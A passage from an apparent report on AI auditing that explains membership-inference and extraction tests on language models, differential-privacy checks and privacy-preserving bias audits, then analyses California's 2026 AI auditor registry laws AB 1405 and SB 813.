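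The two sets differ in more than membership. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Das and others trained a simple classifier on word counts, with no access to the language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published attack on that test set. Since the classifier could not have measured a leak from a model it never queried, the published attacks' high scores were also weak evidence of leakage. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a review of about 50 papers, also found that mismatched sets inflate the usual measures even if the model has memorised nothing more.

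Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using models whose developers had published the training data, its order, and copies of the model saved partway through training. For one of these copies, they counted texts used in training before it was saved as members and texts used afterwards as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two sets should differ only by chance. Word-count classifiers could not distinguish them. None of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

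That result could mean that language models hardly leak membership or that those attacks were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the second explanation by training more than 4,000 models for the likelihood ratio attack. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack clearly beat guessing on several models, but its AUC never reached 0.7 under realistic training conditions.

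Training on the same data repeatedly increased the risk. When a small model was trained once on the whole dataset, the AUC was 0.62. When the same kind of model was trained twice on half the data, for the same total amount of training, the AUC was 0.74. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. A hospital that trains a small model repeatedly on its own notes may therefore face a greater risk than a company that trains a large model once on the web.

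*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, and one of the simplest did as well as any. Detection was easiest for curated maths problems, while the best averages on ordinary pre-training text were only about 0.6. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two sets, the AUC shifted by as much as 0.42.

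A membership test is still a poor way for one person to find out whether a company used her data. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not. An outsider also can't easily train thousands of comparison models, and the attacks in *OLMo-Detect* need word probabilities that a chatbot may not display.

### Models that reproduce their training text

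A model can also repeat passages of its training data word for word. In the talk *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning*, Bellet (2025) cites work by Nasr and others on extracting training data from language models in commercial use. The EDPB says that people can obtain personal data from some models by accident. An auditor can look for repeated passages without knowing who is in the training data, for example by checking whether outputs match text that was already on the web.

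Whether a text counts as extractable depends on how many times the auditor tries, because a model may produce different text each time. As with rare stereotypes, an auditor may need thousands of attempts to find a rare passage. If a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, an auditor who makes 2,300 attempts has about a 90% chance of finding it.

Membership and extraction tests can give very different results. Hayes and colleagues checked whether a model would reproduce the texts that their attack had correctly identified as members. The most exposed text would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing it. An auditor therefore needs to run both tests, because an attack can identify a text as training data even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it. The model in this study was small and had seen its data only once, so the result may not hold for large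 commercial models.

### Limiting leakage with differential privacy

Differential privacy, mentioned earlier as a way to add noise to advertising statistics, can also limit what a model reveals. The developer adds randomness during training so that no single person's record can change the result much. Bellet gives the definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

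Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, including a person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The limit is about 1.1 times when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when it is 1, and 22,000 times when it is 10. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.01 and 0.1 among typical values but notes that values of up to 10 occur in practice, and that Apple reports using 4 or 8. Because the limit varies so much with ε, a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε guarantees very little.

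The randomness usually makes a model less accurate, so a developer has a reason to add too little. The developer may also make a programming mistake. Either way, an auditor can use membership inference to check the privacy claim.

### Checking a claimed ε

Let S be all the models that lead the auditor's test to classify a certain record as a member. If the record was in the training data, the probability of that result is the test's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition then becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

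ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If an auditor's test has a TPR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0.01, and δ is 0, then ε must be at least ln(0.20/0.01) = ln 20, or about 3.0. A developer who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because at that level no test with an FPR of 0.01 could have a TPR above 0.027.

The auditor only has estimates of these rates, so the bound needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the test classifies the record as a member in 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. At the usual 95% confidence level, the TPR could be as low as 17.6% and the FPR as high as 1.8%, so the auditor can say only that ε is at least about 2.3. With 100 models of each kind and the same rates, the bound falls to about 0.8, which is too low to contradict a claimed ε of 1.

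The number of models also limits what an auditor can disprove. Even a test that made no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind would establish only that ε is at least 5.6, so it could not refute a false claim that ε is at most 8.

### Auditing from a single training run

Training a large language model 2,000 times for an audit is impractical, so an auditor can instead plant many artificial records, often called canaries, in one training run. The auditor writes 1,000 canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After the developer trains the model, the auditor picks the canaries it is most confident about and guesses whether each was included.

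If δ is 0, the chance that a guess is right is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for an ε of 1. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. If ε were 1, a score that high would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 audits, so the auditor can reject the claim that ε is 1. With 95% confidence, ε is at least about 1.6.

The bound is often looser than one computed from many training runs, because the canaries share a single model and can interfere with each other. The auditor also has to be involved before training starts. Carlini and colleagues point out that planting records changes the training process and adds to its cost, so most auditors run membership inference on the finished model.

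### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

An auditor can use an attack to disprove a claimed ε, but not to confirm it. If an attack's TPR and FPR are both 1%, the formula gives ε ≥ ln 1 = 0, which is true of every possible ε. This result could mean that the model is private or that the attack is weak.

Attacks also improve. The likelihood ratio attack exposed records that earlier tests had missed, and it succeeded on language models where attacks that needed less computation had done little better than chance. Bellet notes that if nobody could infer membership, every stronger attack on the training data would fail too. This makes membership inference a sensible first test, but the reasoning holds only if even the best possible membership attack fails, and an auditor can run only known attacks. The EDPB accordingly treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

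A mathematical guarantee would be stronger, provided the developer trained the model the way it claims. Bellet describes a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove that it did, without revealing its data or its model. But the method is practical only for models with up to about 10,000 parameters, and the largest models in *OLMo-Detect* have 32 billion.

### Who is most exposed

An average leakage rate can hide differences between groups, just as an average error rate can. Suppose a test identifies 0.5% of the training records from a majority group and 5.5% of those from a minority group that makes up the remaining tenth of the data. The overall rate is 1%, although people in the minority are 11 times as exposed. The EDPB's standard applies to every individual, so a low average would not satisfy it.

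Hayes and colleagues found that long texts and texts with unusual words tended to be easier to identify as part of the training data. People whose names, languages or circumstances are rare in that data could therefore be more exposed, and many of them will belong to minorities. This is only indirect evidence that minorities are worse off, because the researchers sorted texts by length and wording, not by the race or ethnicity of the people in them. An auditor could test the idea by calculating the TPR for each group at the same low FPR, but would need to know the race of the people in the training data.

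### Bias audits need sensitive data

Bias audits have the same difficulty, and collecting data on race creates another set of sensitive records that could leak. Many of New York's hiring audits lacked data on race for some applicants. The EDPB says a company may process personal data to avoid bias if it states this purpose clearly and no other data would do, a condition much like the AI Act's.

Even when the data exists, its holders may not want to share it. A bank might want to check a vendor's credit model on its own customers without showing the vendor their records, and the vendor might not want to show the bank its model. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) offers software that runs the audit without either side revealing its records or model to the other.

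PrivFair splits every number into random pieces. To hide the number 7 among three servers, the bank could pick two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 45 and 80, and then choose 82 as the third so that the total, 207, ends in 07. Each server receives two of the three pieces. The pieces 45 and 80 reveal nothing about the 7, because the missing piece could be anything from 0 to 99. The vendor splits its model's parameters in the same way. The servers can add and multiply the hidden numbers by working on the pieces and exchanging messages, so together they can run the model on every customer and calculate each group's rates. Only the bank combines the final pieces to get the rates.

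Encryption slows the calculation but does not change the results. The table gives the running times for a 47-parameter credit model and a 1.48-million-parameter network that recognises emotions in photographs.

| Audit | Servers | If servers may only snoop | If servers may also cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model, 200 people | 3 | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Credit model, 200 people | 2 | 3.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
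| Emotion recognition, 56 images | 3 | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Emotion recognition, 56 images | 2 | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours |

The three-server version is much faster, but it is secure only if at most one server is dishonest. With two servers, each side can run its own and doesn't have to trust anyone else. Pentyala and colleagues consider long running times acceptable because audits are rarely urgent. That is reasonable for a credit model, but running time grows in proportion to the amount of data, so checking 10,000 images with the strictest settings would take about three months, and a large language model would take too long to audit. Encryption also doesn't guarantee that the vendor submitted the model its customers use.

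### Releasing protected data once

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a different exchange, called P2NIA. The auditor tells the company how many records it wants and which group it is concerned about. The company runs its model on its own data, protects the results with differential privacy and releases them once. The auditor calculates the gap between groups from these results and never queries the model.

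One advantage is that the file reflects the people the company deals with. The researchers trained a model on Californian data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The true gap between men and women in its predictions was 0.01, but estimates based on people from other states were wrong by 0.13 on average. An outside auditor who has to guess who a company's customers are could make the same kind of mistake.

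The simplest way to protect the file is to change some of the entries at random. For a characteristic with k possible values, the company keeps the true value with probability

p = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise substitutes another value. For a yes-or-no answer and an ε of 1.1, p is 0.75. If 30% of people truly answered yes, the file will show about 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 40%. The auditor knows p, so it can work backwards: (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30. The auditor recovers the group's rate, but can't be sure of any one person's answer.

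Protecting privacy makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the auditor would need about four and a half times as many people to estimate the share as accurately as with the original answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tried generating artificial records that preserve the relationships between group, outcome and the model's decision. These records gave more accurate results at an ε of 10, but on one of the two datasets the results were unstable at intermediate values of ε.

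Most of the paper's main results use an ε of 10, which is weak protection. At that level, the random method would change a single yes-or-no answer only about once in 22,000 times. The comparison with ordinary auditing also favors P2NIA, because the hypothetical outside auditor chose each characteristic at random from all possible values, whereas a competent auditor would at least use census data on how common each value is.

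The larger problem is that the company produces the file, so a dishonest company could invent fair results, and the auditor could not catch it with surprise questions or a private set of test cases. PrivFair at least lets the investigator choose which people to test the model on. Both methods require somebody to already know which group each person belongs to, so neither would help an employer that never asked its applicants for that information.

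## California's registry of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who audit AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars anyone not on it from carrying out certain audits. SB 813 creates a more selective status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks. Neither law requires a company to commission an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise.

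### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

Clients usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that reports a serious fault risks losing next year's work. To protect itself without lying, it can agree to a narrow question, accept whatever test data the client supplies, or describe a bad result in mild terms.

Some of the clearest evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements.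 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The researchers made all these changes at the same time, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than bias. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two honest auditors of the same hiring tool may disagree because they use different measures of fairness.

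Researchers have made related proposals. Raji and colleagues studied audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that requiring audits would achieve little without institutions to support outside auditors. They proposed, among other things, an oversight board for auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people who carried out algorithmic audits or closely related work. It recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors.

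*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups, academics and consultants, and found that only some led to accountability. This fits the face recognition case, where companies fixed their products after researchers published the error rates under the companies' names. An auditor who reports only to the client can't create that kind of public pressure.

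### How financial auditing dealt with the same problem

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. In effect, it also makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top financial post at the client. A public board inspects audit firms and can fine them.

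Clients still pay their auditors, and inspectors still find many poor audits. In 2023 the board's staff estimated that in about 46% of the audits they inspected, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions. That figure overstates the problem, because inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits and weak evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The estimate is possible only because someone other than the client reviews the auditors' files.

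Financial auditors also have detailed rules on how a company should record its sales and debts. There are no agreed rules on how equal a hiring tool's selection rates should be, or on whether selection rates are the right thing to compare. California could copy the accounting profession's rules on independence fairly quickly, but agreeing on standards for bias will take longer.

### Which audits require registration

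The final text of the registry law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. Internal controls are a company's own checks, such as a rule that staff must test every model for bias before release.

The enacted definition is broader than an earlier version, which covered only audits that a state law required. Suppose a law requires developers of medical software to make reasonable efforts to reduce bias, and a developer hires an auditor to check its bias-testing procedure. No law requires that audit, but the auditor would still have to register from 2029 because the procedure is one of the developer's controls for complying with the law.

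The definition is also narrower in that it centers on controls, and an auditor who checks controls examines whether the company has a sensible procedure and follows it. It is unclear whether the definition covers an audit that looks only at outcomes, such as applicants' selection rates. The first examination of pymetrics, which mostly checked the company's procedures, would fit the definition well. The later study, which found adverse impact among real applicants, probably would not. Academics and journalists who test a system from outside without a client also seem to fall outside the law, since it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

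### What a registered auditor must disclose

An auditor registers by giving the state's Government Operations Agency its name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also supply its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor can redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The agency does not test whether the auditor is competent, so registration is much weaker than the accreditation some researchers have proposed.

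After an audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report that covers:

- the scope, the results and the evidence behind them
- any deficiencies, with ways to fix them where appropriate
- whether the client followed its own safety standards, where these are within the audit's scope
- the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the data or access the auditor received

The last item is valuable because New York's published audits often left the source of the data unclear. But California's law does not require the auditor or the client to publish the report or send it to the agency. The auditor only has to keep its records for ten years. Californians will have an official list of auditors, which New York lacks, but no right to see the auditors' work. In New York, the public can read some of the audits.

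### Working for the auditee before and after

The law bars an auditor from taking on a client if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie. An auditor also cannot assess a system or process that it helped design or run.

Legislators weakened several other limits before the bill passed. The table compares the enacted text with the version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

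| | 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Registration required from | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Taking a job with the client after the audit | Banned for 12 months | Banned only during the audit |
| Having worked for the client in the previous 12 months | Auditor could not do the audit | Applies only to individuals who had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, what is being audited |
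| Knowingly misrepresenting material facts in the report | Explicitly banned | No explicit ban, but the auditor must be objective in reporting |
| Disclosing the client's confidential information | Allowed only in listed situations | No specific rule |

Under the final version, an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the client a few days later. The law forbids seeking or negotiating for the job during the audit, but an auditor who hopes for an offer has a reason to be lenient before any negotiation begins. Sarbanes-Oxley imposes its one-year wait for this reason. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, California's law does not explicitly ban auditors from selling the client other services. It also does not limit how many years in a row an auditor can keep the same client.

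Licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from the law's independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards. The state accountancy board investigates their violations. This avoids duplicate rules for firms that already have strict ones, but two auditors doing the same work could answer to different bodies.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and penalties

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. If an audit firm's employees have reasonable cause to believe that the firm is breaking the law, it may not stop them from reporting this through the website or to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and it may not retaliate against them. These protections do not cover the client's employees, who may be the first to notice that an auditor has missed something. Industry groups that opposed the bill argued that existing law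 protected whistleblowers well enough.

The agency may investigate a report it receives, but it does not have to. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. The auditor first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law sets no fine. It also lists no penalty for conducting a covered audit without registering, though the Attorney General might be able to act under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

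Removal could still be a serious threat. Suppose an auditor has ten clients, each paying $100,000 a year, and expects to keep them for five years. A harsh report might cost it $500,000 by losing one client, while losing its registration could cost it all ten, or $5 million. If the auditor cared only about money, it would be tempted to soften a report whenever it thought the chance of being removed for doing so was below 10%.

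That chance may well be low, because the agency does not receive the reports and the people best placed to complain work for the auditor or the client. New York's enforcement agency also relied on complaints and received few. Routine inspection of a sample of audits, as in financial auditing, would be a stronger deterrent. California's agency can adopt further rules, but the law does not direct it to inspect anyone.

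Running the registry may also be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of the programme. If 100 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small non-profit.

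### Independent verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, changed even more. Under the 2025 version, if a private body approved by the Attorney General had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The enacted version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), treats an audit that follows a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

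This change is sensible because a presumption in developers' favour would have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Now a court can ask who carried out the audit, what it covered and whether it dealt with the harm in the case.

By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its methods for assessing risk and how it manages conflicts of interest. A verification organisation can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over misrepresentations in an audit report.

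A ban on fees that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive for auditors to report favourably. Auditors still have a reason to please companies that might hire them again, because a company can pay one organisation in full for a critical assessment and choose another the next time. The law's safeguards leave the choice of auditor to the company, whereas part of the Gujarat experiment was to take that choice away.

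The agency must hold working groups on the standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", so people affected by biased systems are not guaranteed a place.

A release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary and the first of its kind in the country. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, instead describes California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

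### Few laws give these auditors work on bias

The laws' effect on bias auditing depends on whether other laws give companies a reason to hire an auditor. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in *SB 813* (2026) that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, despite several attempts. The table shows the most relevant current laws.

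| Law | Main duty | Independent audit required? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 503 (2026) | Developers of clinical decision tools must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable bias | No |
| California employment regulations (2025) | Bans on job discrimination apply to automated decisions | No, but bias testing can count as evidence |
| California SB 947 (2026) | Employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers | No |
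| California SB 1119 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots must assess and reduce risks to children | Yes |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026) | Large developers of the most advanced models must manage catastrophic risks | Yes, every year |

The two laws that require outside audits deal with child safety and catastrophic risk. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe the child safety audits as the only ones of their kind in the United States. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July.

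An earlier version of SB 503 required developers to submit their tools to outside auditors and publish a summary of the results, which could have made the bill the main source of bias work for auditors. Legislators removed both requirements, and Newsom signed the amended bill on 30 September, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A developer might still hire an auditor to show that its efforts were reasonable, especially after a case like the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness.

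A much broader bill, AB 1018, would have required outside audits of systems used for important decisions about people, with a public summary. The state Senate had still not voted on it in July 2026, two months before the session ended.

By contrast, Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, as passed, required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Companies using the systems had to carry out impact assessments, but could do so themselves. In 2025, legislators postponed the start of these duties from February to June 2026.

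### Federal attempts to override state rules

Congress can override state AI rules, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. It could not repeal any state law, but it gave states reason to expect lawsuits.

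A federal system could also resemble California's. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill under which a federal centre would license independent verification organisations. Large developers of advanced models would have to hire one twice a year. The requirement would not cover ordinary hiring or welfare tools, so most bias audits would still depend on state and city law even if Congress adopted it.

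The White House has favoured a lighter approach. WilmerHale notes that in late September leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a plan that relies more on industry self-regulation than on government oversight.

### Did California act too early?

Business groups argued that the state was regulating a profession that barely existed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told legislators in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources, and that it preferred impact assessments. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett, testifying for the California Chamber of Commerce, called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would create distrust. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance also feared that California's rules would diverge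 from national and international standards still under development.

The objection about standards has some merit. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so an auditor can register and sell bias audits even where no such standards exist. A client could then present the auditor's registration number as a sign of quality, despite the state's notice that it does not endorse any auditor.

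But New York's experience suggests that companies will buy and advertise audits whether or not standards exist. A registry at least requires auditors to state their methods and tell the client about gaps in their evidence. Some of the same business groups had told legislators that auditors needed professional standards, independence and consequences for misconduct. They can reasonably argue that AB 1405 provides too little of these, but that is a reason to strengthen it. The case for waiting is stronger for compulsory audits, which could force companies to pay for work of unknown quality.

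Supporters included privacy and AI safety groups and the auditing organisation Eticas. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that a registry would help companies that had never bought an audit to find a qualified auditor. OpenAI backed both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic had called for compulsory outside testing of advanced models and supported the Illinois law, but it was not among SB 813's registered supporters in July 2026. Its proposal included government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would do more than either California law to separate auditors' income from the companies they examine.

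The state's voluntary approach may not last. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that, nine days after signing the two laws, the governor ordered agencies to draft new safety rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight on 18 November.
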